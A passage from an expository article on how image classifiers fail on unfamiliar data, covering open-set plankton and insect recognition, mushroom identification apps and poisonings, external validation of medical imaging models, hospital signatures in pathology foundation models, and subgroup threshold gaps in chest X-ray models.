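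In the simulation, ten groups of 21 cases were available for calibration. The older method put a weight of 1/11, or 9%, on an infinite error, which is more than the 5% allowed, so its 95% sets were infinite. The newer method drops one of the ten groups, which makes the new group's weight 1/10. With 14 cases from the new group, it uses seven to adapt the model and has known errors for the other seven, leaving seven missing from the full 21. Half of the new group's weight falls on these missing cases, which is exactly the 5% allowed, so the sets are finite from 14 cases on. With 20 cases, they contained the correct answer 95% of the time.

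Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants who worked full time in different parts of California, using 20 other areas as the reference. The older method's 90% intervals were $531,277 wide on average and contained the true income 98.3% of the time. With 20 people from the new area, the newer method's intervals averaged $174,906 wide and contained the true income 93.8% of the time. Both methods met the 90% target, but the older method's intervals were so wide that they were of little use for predicting a person's income.

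The new method still averages over groups, and it adds the assumption that a group's size is unrelated to what its data are like. Hospitals could easily violate this assumption, since large research hospitals often treat different patients from small clinics. Moderate violations did little harm in the paper's tests, but the guarantee doesn't apply when the assumption is violated.

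## Species absent from the training data

Species surveys test these warnings under realistic conditions. Biologists keep photographing species that are absent from their models' training data, and an expert can often identify each organism afterwards.

### Plankton counts

Monitoring programmes count plankton, the organisms that drift in seas and lakes, because changes in the mix can reflect a change in nutrients or a harmful bloom. Automatic cameras now take far more pictures than people can sort. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on some of the kinds in each of three image collections, then tested them on both those kinds and the withheld ones. The withheld kinds included non-living things that the cameras also pick up, such as bubbles, fibres and beads. Each classifier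 was a pretrained DINOv2 network with a newly trained last layer.

| Collection | Images | Kinds in training | Withheld kinds | Accuracy on known kinds | Withheld images with confidence of 0.90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooScan (Baltic Sea animals) | 22,753 | 10 | 10 | 96.6% | 28.0% |
| IFCB (Baltic Sea algae and similar) | 63,074 | 41 | 9 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| ZooLake (a Swiss lake) | 17,940 | 19 | 16 | 97.6% | 38.5% |

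About 90% of the images of known kinds also had a confidence of 0.90 or more, so a high score was only weak evidence that an image was familiar. In the ZooScan images, the classifier mistakenly gave a confidence of at least 0.90 to 57% of the bubbles and fibres, compared with 24% of the unfamiliar animals.

The wrong labels were concentrated in particular known kinds. The ZooScan classifier labelled most bivalves (such as mussels) as gastropods (snails), and it often labelled fibres as calanoid copepods, which are small crustaceans. A likely reason is that pictures of one kind share most of their features, so the last layer gives them similar scores and the same label.

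These errors do not average out in a count. Suppose a water sample gives 500 images, of which 100 show bivalves, which are absent from the training data, 50 show gastropods and 350 show nine other known kinds. If the classifier labels every bivalve a gastropod, the gastropod count triples from 50 to 150. If it spread the bivalves evenly over the ten known kinds, the count would rise only to 60. The count would still triple with 50,000 images instead of 500, and an increase in bivalves would be recorded as an increase in gastropods.

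Chen and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the true share $p_i$ of each known kind, plus a bin for unknowns, with the estimated share $\hat p_i$:

$$\text{distortion}=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat p_i-p_i|.$$

In the example, gastropods are 20 percentage points too high and unknowns 20 points too low, so the distortion is 0.20. It would also be 0.20 if the bivalves were spread evenly, so the measure does not show whether all the error is in one species. A biologist would need the separate counts to determine that.

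Sending low-confidence images to the unknown bin can increase the distortion, because a strict cut-off also discards known organisms. This can happen even though confidence was a good detector of unknown organisms here by the usual standard, with an AUC between 0.88 and 0.92. If the cut-off sent all 100 bivalves in the example and half of the 400 other organisms to the unknown bin, the bin would hold 60% of the images instead of 20%. The distortion would be 0.40, twice as large as with no cut-off.

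Chen and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments. They assembled communities of 500 images each, with different mixtures of known and withheld kinds, and compared several ways of choosing the confidence cut-off from validation data. The table gives the average distortion in the test communities.

| How they chose the cut-off | ZooScan | IFCB | ZooLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
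| Keep 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Minimise distortion in validation communities | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

Rejecting nearly all the unknowns badly distorted the counts, almost entirely because known organisms were rejected too. Compared with a cut-off that keeps 95% of known images, one calibrated on whole communities reduced distortion by 12% on ZooScan, 8% on IFCB and about 1% on ZooLake. Scoring images by their distance from the average features of each known kind helped more on ZooLake, bringing distortion down to 0.091. Confidence had the higher AUC on the same images, so a developer choosing by AUC would have picked the worse detector for counting.

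The calibration also depends on the validation communities resembling later ones. In one ZooScan test, unknowns made up 10% of the validation communities and 71% of the test communities, mostly from a single withheld kind, and the calibrated cut-off transferred poorly. It also did worse than an ordinary cut-off when bubbles and fibres made up 20% or 40% of the images, because the validation communities with unknowns had contained neither. A lake manager can calibrate for unknowns like those already on file, but the next invasive species may not resemble them.

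### Unfamiliar insects

Chen and colleagues' classifiers had to choose from at most 41 names. Large models that accept pictures and text can instead answer with any name that appeared in their training text, or with "Unknown". *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on insects.

Half of the 200 species were probably in the models' training data, and their photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify wildlife. The other half were rare insects that a team led by the entomologist Harold Greeney photographed in Ecuador, Brazil and Panama, mostly at lights set up to attract moths. Some of these may be new to science, but Chiranjeevi and colleagues claim only that the training data almost certainly included few or no labelled pictures of the rare insects.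 The experts identified most of them only to order or family.

Biologists sort organisms into nested groups. An order, such as Lepidoptera (moths and butterflies), contains families, which contain genera, which contain species. The models had to name all four levels for each insect, answer "Unknown" where they were unsure, and explain their choices. The scores below are F1 scores, which use the same formula as the Dice score but count images instead of pixels.

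| Level | Familiar species, lowest to highest model | Unfamiliar species, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 43–100% | 24–53% |
| Family | 23–44% | 4–17% |
| Genus | 1–14% | – |
| Species | 0–3% | – |

Much stronger models have since replaced all twelve, so these figures describe 2025. Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned to replace a quarter of the images every three months, partly because images that have been online for a while can end up in the training data of later models.

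The species scores were almost zero even for familiar insects, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason the models failed to name species. The drop in order and family scores from familiar to unfamiliar insects is more relevant, but it has several possible causes. The two sets came from different photographers, cameras and continents, and Chiranjeevi and colleagues had picked the iNaturalist pictures for clearly visible anatomy.

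They also measured whether the models withheld a species name when they should. For an unfamiliar insect, withholding the name was usually right, and the models did this correctly for between 55% and 88% of the images. For a familiar insect, any species name counted as correct, even a wrong one. Claude 3 Opus tied for the best result on unfamiliar insects, at 87.76%, but scored zero on familiar ones, meaning it never named a species for them. The two other models with the same score on unfamiliar insects named a species for 5% or fewer of the familiar ones. A model that always answers "Unknown" would evidently score 87.76% on unfamiliar insects. The score is below 100% probably because experts had named 12 of the unfamiliar species.

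GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave a species name for 61% of the familiar insects, but its species score was 0.0%. Its genus score was 8%, so most of the names were probably in the wrong genus.

An entomologist also reviewed about 20 cases in which a model had given a more specific identification than the expert could. One model identified a moth as *Rivula propinqualis* from its straw-yellow colour, its resting posture and faint stripes on its forewings. The entomologist at first found this plausible, then judged it unlikely because many unrelated genera share those traits and tropical members of *Rivula* have different markings.

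### Why a coarser name can be right

An undescribed moth is a missing class if the task is to name species, but only a missing subpopulation if the task is to name orders, because the training data include thousands of other moths and butterflies.

Shared features also help a model place a new species in a broader group. Nearly all moths and butterflies have scaly wings, so a model can learn this feature from familiar species and find it on a new one. The features that separate a species from similar ones, such as the position of a wing spot, may belong to that species alone. The missing mass is also smaller for broader groups.

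A classifier trained on species can fall back to a broader group by adding up its probabilities:

$$P(\text{group})=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{group}}p_s .$$

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a moth species that was not in its training data, and it assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24 to three known moths and 0.18 to a beetle. The moth probabilities add up to 0.82, so a system that gives the most specific name with a probability of at least 0.8 would answer "moth".

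This works when the model spreads its probability over relatives of the new species. It fails when the model is confidently wrong. A bivalve that scores 0.95 as a gastropod never reaches the step where probabilities are added up, and adding them would not have helped. Bivalves and gastropods are both molluscs, so "mollusc" would have been a correct answer, but gastropods were the only molluscs among the ten kinds in training. The classifier could not learn what molluscs have in common apart from what gastropods look like. Fibres have no correct group at any level.

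The broader name also has to be useful. "Moth" may be enough to decide which specialist should examine a specimen. But a forager can't decide whether to eat a mushroom knowing only that it is an *Amanita*, because the genus includes both the death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom.

### New fungi and unequal costs

*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) splits its data by date, whereas most tests of unseen species rely on somebody choosing what to withhold. Its data are about 350,000 records from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where volunteers have submitted photographs for twenty years and experts check the names. Records up to the end of 2021 are for training, those from 2022 are for validation and those from 2023 are for testing. Any species in the later years that has no training examples is labelled "unknown".

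The split therefore contains the new species that a model released at the end of 2021 would have encountered, at the rate they actually appeared. The mix of familiar species can also change from year to year. "New" here means new to the Danish records, so the web images used to pretrain a network may include these species.

The best network correctly identified 70% of the photographs of familiar species. Its average F1 score over all species was only about 40%, because it did badly on the many rare ones. Using the largest raw score to tell new species from familiar ones gave the best AUC, 0.839. But when the cut-off was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, no method classified more than 36.9% of the other group correctly.

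Even a few training examples considerably improve a model's chance of identifying a species. Picek and colleagues put species with fewer than five training records into a separate test. The best method used a network pretrained on biological images to compare each photograph with the average features of every species, and it picked the right one of more than 2,000 species 21.8% of the time. The same method would never identify a species with no records, because it would have no average for that species.

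FungiTastic also proposes two scoring methods that penalise some errors more than others. One penalises calling a poisonous mushroom edible far more than calling an edible one poisonous, which at worst leaves a forager with no mushrooms. The other gives the heavier penalty for failing to recognise that a species is new.

Picek and colleagues' main experiments do not use these costs, but the effect on a decision is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous. Let wasting an edible mushroom cost 1 and eating a poisonous one cost $C$. Eating it then has an expected cost of $pC$ and leaving it has an expected cost of $1-p$, so eating is the better choice only if

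$$p<\frac{1}{1+C}.$$

With $C=100$, $p$ has to be below 1%. That rules out the odourless death cap, which the XGBoost trees scored at 5%, but also most of the edible mushrooms.

For a new species, the model's $p$ means little, and a forager would do better to use a rough overall rate. 张 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report from Chinese state television, quotes an expert's estimate that China has about 4,000 recorded species of large fungi, while the literature lists 400 to 600 poisonous ones, or at least 10%. At that rate, eating an unrecognised mushroom makes sense only if being poisoned is less than nine times as bad as going without an edible one. Recognising that a species is new is therefore enough to decide whether to eat it, even with no other information about it, which is a good argument for FungiTastic's second set of costs.

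### Mushroom identification apps

The public already uses such models. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* listed several popular apps in October 2021, including one that could recognise 210 species, another that could recognise 530, and Mushroom Identificator, which could recognise 900. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) cites a US Food and Drug Administration figure of more than 5,000 fleshy species in North America, most of which nobody has tested for toxicity. Even if all 900 of Mushroom Identificator's species grew there, the app would cover less than a fifth of the total. Its list could still include a much larger share of a forager's finds, because people mostly come across common species. About 15 of the North American species are known to be deadly and another 60 to be toxic, so whether an app's list includes those 75 matters more than its length.

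An Australian study from 2023, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, was done after a rise in poisonings in which apps had identified poisonous species as edible. Three researchers separately tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, and a mycologist confirmed each species. Picture Mushroom identified 49% correctly, and Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each identified 35%. The apps have changed since, and people who send a picture to a poisons centre are not typical foragers, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

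Mushroom Identificator recognised 67% of the death caps in the test, Picture Mushroom 60% and iNaturalist 27%. Since each app gave the right name at least once, the species must be on all three lists. Adding more species to those lists would therefore not have fixed the apps' errors on death caps.

A larger test appeared in the journal *npj Science of Food* in 2026. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times article *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports that the study tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten, and one result identified a mushroom as an apple.

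These overall error rates combine errors on species that are on a tool's list with errors on species that are not. A tool can never correctly name a species missing from its list, so the share of photographs showing such species cannot be larger than the tool's error rate. For the best tool, that limit is about one photograph in seven. If 10% of the photographs showed species missing from its list, its error rate on the listed species would be about 5%, and if none did, about 14%. For the worst tool, the limit is over 90%, so almost any share is possible. Its list may have included few of the species, or it may have included them all and the tool recognised hardly any.

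Better photographs and more training examples can reduce errors on known species, but for a species that is not on the model's list, the only safe output is no name. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times reports that accuracy collapses when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, the light is poor, or the mushroom is still a young button. Experienced pickers also use its smell, its texture, what it is growing on and the time of year, but the app receives none of this information. Some of it is easy to supply. In a test of six genera in FungiTastic, adding the habitat, the month and the material the fungus grew on raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

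Some plant apps withhold names. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* reports that Flora Incognita gives no suggestion when its best score is below 0.2, and more than one when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. This protects users from the weakest guesses. But if its scores behaved like those of the plankton classifiers, between a quarter and a half of the images of unknown species would score 0.9 or more, and the app would show a single name for each.

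张 reports that in July 2026 three members of a family in the Chinese province of Guizhou were poisoned by wild mushrooms they had cooked after an AI tool told them the mushrooms were "non-toxic". The report names neither the mushroom nor the tool, so it is unclear whether the species was in the tool's training data. An expert quoted in the report says that such tools first find the most similar labelled photographs and then look up whether that species is poisonous. If the photographs don't include the user's species, the tool looks up a different one and may return correct information about the wrong mushroom.

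The French food safety agency, ANSES, advises people not to eat any mushroom that only an app has identified. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, supports that advice and warns that people may wait longer to see a doctor after eating a mushroom that an app labelled harmless.

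## Medical imaging models in new hospitals and patient groups

A hospital can test a model on old scans with known diagnoses before anyone relies on it. In the many published external validations of this kind, most imaging models did worse on outside data than on their developers' data, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot.

### How much accuracy falls elsewhere

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested 86 algorithms on both internal and external data. Of these algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data, and 21 (24%) performed worse by 0.10 or more on a scale of 0 to 1. According to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, AuntMinnie's news report on the review, the AUC changed by less than 0.05 in either direction for just under half of the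 algorithms, and fewer than 5% improved by more than that. When an ill person is compared with a healthy one, a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the chance that the healthy person scores higher, from 10% to 20%.

Another review from 2022, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare the two kinds of result in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

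Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. Noise may be part of the reason, because the outside datasets were usually smaller. With 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a drop of 0.05 could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues also mention possible publication bias. If developers tend not to publish poor results on outside data, the real drops are larger than the published ones.

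Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for newer studies of CT and MRI models. They screened 318 records and excluded 211 for lacking external validation. Six studies met all their criteria. One, on cancer that had spread to bone, reported accuracy, which fell from 92.3% on the developers' data to 91.1% on outside data. The table gives the results of the other five in the same order.

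| Task | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither (chest CT) | 0.91 → 0.90 | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer (MRI) | 0.95 → 0.91 | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Nasopharynx study (MRI) | 0.92 → 0.88 | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions (brain MRI) | 0.95 → 0.93 | – | – |
| Neck fractures (CT) | – | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

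Suleman and colleagues report a median AUC drop of about 0.03, but only four of the studies give an AUC for both internal and external data. Even if those four were a random sample of all such studies, the range of their drops, 0.01 to 0.04, would have only an 87.5% chance of containing the true median. The median loss in the older review was at most 0.05, so the newer figure is hardly evidence of progress. The newer review also contains errors, such as listing the nasopharynx study as one of prostate cancer in its table and saying that performance was consistently lower on external data, although two of the specificities rose.

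### A fracture detector at a new trauma centre

A neck-fracture detector from a 2022 competition of the Radiological Society of North America had the largest drop in the table. Researchers tested it on 50 scans with a fracture and 50 without, all from a trauma centre that had supplied no competition data. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 50 scans without a fracture, giving a specificity of 70%. With so few scans, the true specificity could be between about 56% and 81%, but even 81% is well below the original 94%.

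The difference matters in practice because most scans show no fracture. If 7% of scans show one, roughly the rate at one trauma centre, 94% specificity results in about 56 false alarms per 1,000 scans, and 70% specificity results in about 279.

Suleman and colleagues call the new patients elderly and suggest that changes in older necks made the model less accurate. The patients' mean age was 58, compared with 53.5 in the competition data. Worn vertebrae were common among the errors, so age may well have contributed, but a difference of under five years seems too small to explain a loss of 24 points. The hospital was also different, and the scanners and mix of injuries probably were too.

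According to AuntMinnie's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported in 2021 that an older fracture detector had the opposite problem, finding only a little over half of the fractures in their scans.

A hospital that finds such a drop needs to know whether a new threshold would fix it. Suppose that the scores of ill and healthy people follow normal curves with the same spread. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

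$$d=\Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations (50% is 0 and 84% is about 1). Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity but leaves $d$ the same.

For the COVID-19 model, $d$ was 2.31 on the developers' data and 2.32 on outside data, so it separated the patients as well as before. Its lower sensitivity probably means only that scores in the new hospital were lower overall. For the fracture detector, $d$ fell from 2.59 to 1.60, equivalent to AUC falling from about 0.97 to 0.87. Changing the detector's threshold on the new data could reduce false alarms only by missing more fractures.

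### Models that carried over

Some groups of models lose very little accuracy on average in external validation. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) pooled studies of models that predict from MRI scans whether prostate cancer will return. The average AUC was 0.86 in internal validation and 0.84 in external validation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the prediction interval for external validation, the range in which a further study's AUC would probably fall, runs from 0.70 to 0.98. The average is therefore little help to a hospital that wants to know how well one model will work on its own patients.

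Results in oesophageal cancer are less encouraging. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has destroyed the tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, AUCs rose slightly in internal validation but fell in external validation. The later models may generalise less well, or researchers may have begun testing them on more demanding external data.

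Suleman and colleagues credit training on data from several hospitals for the small losses in the prostate and bone studies. That is plausible, but these studies differ from the others in many ways, including the disease. The multiple sclerosis study offers a cleaner comparison because its researchers trained the same kind of network with and without artificial lesions made by a second network. On outside data, the AUC was 0.933 for the network trained with the artificial lesions and 0.836 for the one trained without them.

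Researchers can also separate the effect of the scans from that of the patients. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* uses patients who had an MRI at an outside hospital and then another at the researchers' own hospital. Because both sets contain the same patients, any difference in the model's performance must come from the scans or from changes in the disease between the two dates.

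### Hospital signatures in tissue images

A hospital's equipment also affects pathology models. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue stained with dyes. Laboratories use different dyes, staining procedures and slide scanners, so images of the same kind of tissue differ in colour and texture from one hospital to another.

Many recent pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images, most of them not labelled with a diagnosis. The model turns each image into a list of features, and developers train a small classifier on those features for a particular task. If the features reflect which hospital an image came from more strongly than the disease it shows, every classifier built on them starts with that problem.

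de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images of five cancers from five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. Their robustness index compares how many neighbours share the image's cancer type with how many share its medical centre:

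$$R=\frac{b_1+b_2+\cdots+b_n}{h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images. Among the 50 neighbours of image $i$, $b_i$ have the same cancer type as the image and $h_i$ come from the same centre. If on average 30 of the 50 neighbours have the same cancer type and 40 come from the same centre, the index is 0.75.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. The other models, with indices as low as 0.74 for Phikon-v2, grouped images more by hospital than by cancer type. They did so even though the five cancers came from different organs (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and had large biological differences.

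A high index is useful only if the model's features also predict the disease well. In this dataset, two randomly chosen images share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a centre about 21% of the time, so a model with random features would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten real models.

A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features predicted the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83.0%. Models whose features were better for predicting the centre also tended to be better for predicting the cancer type, which made de Jong and colleagues doubt that the accuracy on cancer types would hold in new centres.

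De Jong and colleagues also traced how the hospital signature causes errors, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images most similar to it. If a breast image from hospital A has mostly colon images from hospital A as neighbours, because they share its staining, the classifier labels it "colon". The team looked at misclassified images and the neighbours that had supplied the wrong label. They included only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so that a fifth of those neighbours would come from the image's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the image's own centre.

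All five centres had images in the training data. When an image comes from a new hospital, the training data has no others from that hospital, so its nearest neighbours may come from the known hospital with the most similar staining, regardless of disease.

A later test by Kömen and colleagues covered 20 foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. These scores are on a different scale from de Jong's index, so 0.877 is not directly comparable with 1.2. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for the hospital did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

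Ebbert and Della Corte's own test shows that the problem can arise within a single hospital. They took 2,770 small images from nine prostate biopsies, one per patient, and tested how well classifiers built on seven foundation models distinguished benign tissue from different grades of cancer. When the training and test images came from the same slide, accuracy was 72% to 80%. When the test slide was absent from training, accuracy was 47% to 60%, which was 20 to 27 points lower depending on the model.

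On new slides, Virchow2, the only model to score above 1 in de Jong's test, was 47.2% accurate. Going by the paper's slide counts, a classifier that always gave the most common cancer grade would have averaged about 46%. Part of the gap in accuracy between slides seen in training and new slides also comes from the mix of tissue on each slide, because a classifier trained on a slide learns which grade is common there.

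HistoEncoder, a smaller model trained only on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides, at 59.7%. Its features were also the best for identifying the source slide, with 90.3% accuracy. A strong slide signature therefore suggests that a classifier could use the wrong information, but not that it will. The ranking of the seven models is uncertain because there were only nine slides.

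### Chest X-rays by hospital, age and sex

Chest X-rays also carry signatures of their source. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. The collections were MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from Maryland, CheXpert from Stanford, and PadChest, the Spanish collection in which a model had learned to use the scanner as a shortcut.

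They then trained seven types of network on each collection to detect several lung and heart conditions and tested them on all four. One network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUC of 0.879 on that collection but between 0.478 and 0.501 on the other three, no better than chance. These losses are far larger than those in the reviews, and they vary erratically between similar networks. Of two such networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, one had an AUC of 0.860 and the other 0.485. A real difference between the hospitals should affect both, so something in the training or image preparation probably contributed.

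The labels were also poor. Software had extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports, and it sometimes labelled an image as showing pneumonia when the report had ruled pneumonia out. Two radiologists checked 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. However, the same software had labelled both collections, so different labelling rules cannot explain why models trained on one performed poorly on the other.

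Rafferty and Rajan also measured how well one network did on different groups of patients within each collection. They had patients' ages and sexes for three of the four collections. The table gives each group's share of the images and the network's AUC on that group.

| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 6.3%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 31.1%, 0.966 |
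| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746 | 11.9%, 0.612 | 62.6%, 0.824 |
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798 | 45.4%, 0.901 | 52.9%, 0.913 |
| Men | 65.6%, 0.853 | 54.6%, 0.933 | 47.1%, 0.958 |

They attribute the gaps mainly to each group's share of the data. That fits CheXpert, where the smallest age group has the lowest AUC, but not PadChest. Women and people over 65 are the majority in PadChest, yet the network did worse on women than on men, and worse on people over 65 than on those aged 40 to 64. Disease may look different in older patients, or be harder to tell apart from other changes, regardless of how many older patients are in the training data.

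Some of these figures are also based on very few cases. After the researchers' selection, PadChest had only 48 images with a collapsed lung, so its test set, a tenth of the data, had about five. People under 40 may have contributed one of those or none. Rafferty and Rajan give no margins of error for the groups.

Every group in the table had training examples, so the results cover underrepresented groups and even majorities. They do not measure how a model performs on a group absent from its training data, such as children when the model was trained only on adults.

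### When groups differ at a shared threshold

A model can make more errors in one group even if it ranks that group's images equally well. Suppose scores in group A have a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2 for ill people, both with a standard deviation of 1, and every score in group B is half a point lower. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups. But with a shared threshold of 1, the model finds 84% of the ill people in group A and 69% in group B, and it wrongly flags 16% of the healthy people in A and 7% in B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.5 would make these rates the same in both groups without retraining.

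In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined whether real gaps between groups follow this pattern. They built 117 chest X-ray models by combining nine pretrained networks with classifiers for 13 findings. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to find 80% of positive cases in the validation data. They compared groups within each of the Boston and Stanford hospitals, the only two that had recorded race.

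In Boston, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the 117 models, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, it differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of 6. The AUC did not differ significantly in any model at either hospital.

Among Boston patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 in 100 X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 28 in 100 of White patients. But they also found only 50% of true cases among Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% among White patients. The separation $d$ is nearly the same for both groups, at 1.13 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 1.11 for White patients, which is what a shift in scores would produce. The match is only approximate because the rates are medians over many models.

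Comparing racial groups within one hospital mattered a good deal, because the groups came from the hospitals in different proportions and a difference between hospitals could look like one between races. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all the hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. Treating each image as if it came from a different patient was also misleading. When the researchers shuffled race at random among patients, this method still produced an apparently significant difference in false alarms (before correction for multiple tests) about half the time. Resampling whole patients produced one about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

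Finding no significant difference in AUC doesn't prove that the groups' AUCs are equal. In Boston, the median observed racial difference was 0.060, and it would have needed to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant even before that correction. A real gap of several hundredths could therefore have gone undetected.

The results for sex were similar, with one exception. In PadChest, eight of 54 models had a significant difference in AUC between men and women, and seven of these were for an enlarged heart, which the models detected better in women. Rafferty and Rajan's single network, averaged over several conditions, did better on men in PadChest, so a gap for one condition may not hold for another.

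For age, however, the AUC differed significantly between groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so adjusting thresholds could not remove all of the gap. The AUC also differed by insurance type, but this difference was no longer significant when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age.

Threshold gaps and missing data need different responses. If the model ranks a group's images well, a hospital can use labelled cases from that group to choose a better threshold. The hospital has no such cases for an unseen group, and if the model never learned the features that reveal the disease in that group, no threshold will work. More balanced data may not close a threshold gap. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and the median gap in false alarms was 9.6 per 100, compared with 8.9 for networks pretrained on the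 natural mix. The final classifiers still learned from unbalanced data, so balance at that stage might help. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds.

Differences in appearance, such as skin colour, can matter more in some kinds of image than in others. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that outlined skin lesions with a Dice score of 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin. The scores alone don't show whether the network used a poor cut-off for counting pixels as lesion on dark skin or failed to distinguish the lesion's edge. A developer could find out by trying other cut-offs on labelled images of dark skin.

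### A trial of AI in breast screening

Nearly all the studies above ran models on stored images. The strongest evidence that an imaging model can work in practice comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were alike, and differences in the results can be attributed to how the mammograms were read.

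Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they did so without raising more false alarms. The other cancers in each group were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

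If the two groups were the same size, radiologists without AI found about 282 cancers at screening for every 100 interval cancers, which appear before the next round. With AI, they found about 363, and 88 interval cancers appeared. Screening with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm, so longer follow-up is needed to tell how much the women gained from the rise in sensitivity.

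The trial directly measured results for women like its participants whose mammograms are read in the same way, so nobody has to extrapolate to them from other data. It does not show what would happen in a country with other mammography machines or among women younger than those invited for screening, or how much AI would add where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. It also does not show what would happen in Dwork's rural clinics, which have no data of their own.

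Even within the trial, the average could hide a poor result in a small group. If AI support halved detection from 74% to 37% in a group of women who had 2% of the cancers, overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. A screening programme elsewhere can count its false alarms within weeks or months, but it will not know how many cancers it missed until the next round of screening.

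## Adult imaging models used on children, and what regulators ask

The four main public collections of chest X-rays contain very few children. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, give their share of each:

| Collection | X-rays | Share from children |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | about 112,000 | under 1% |
| CheXpert | about 224,000 | under 2% |
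| MIMIC-CXR | about 377,000 | under 1% |
| PadChest | about 160,000 | about 3% |

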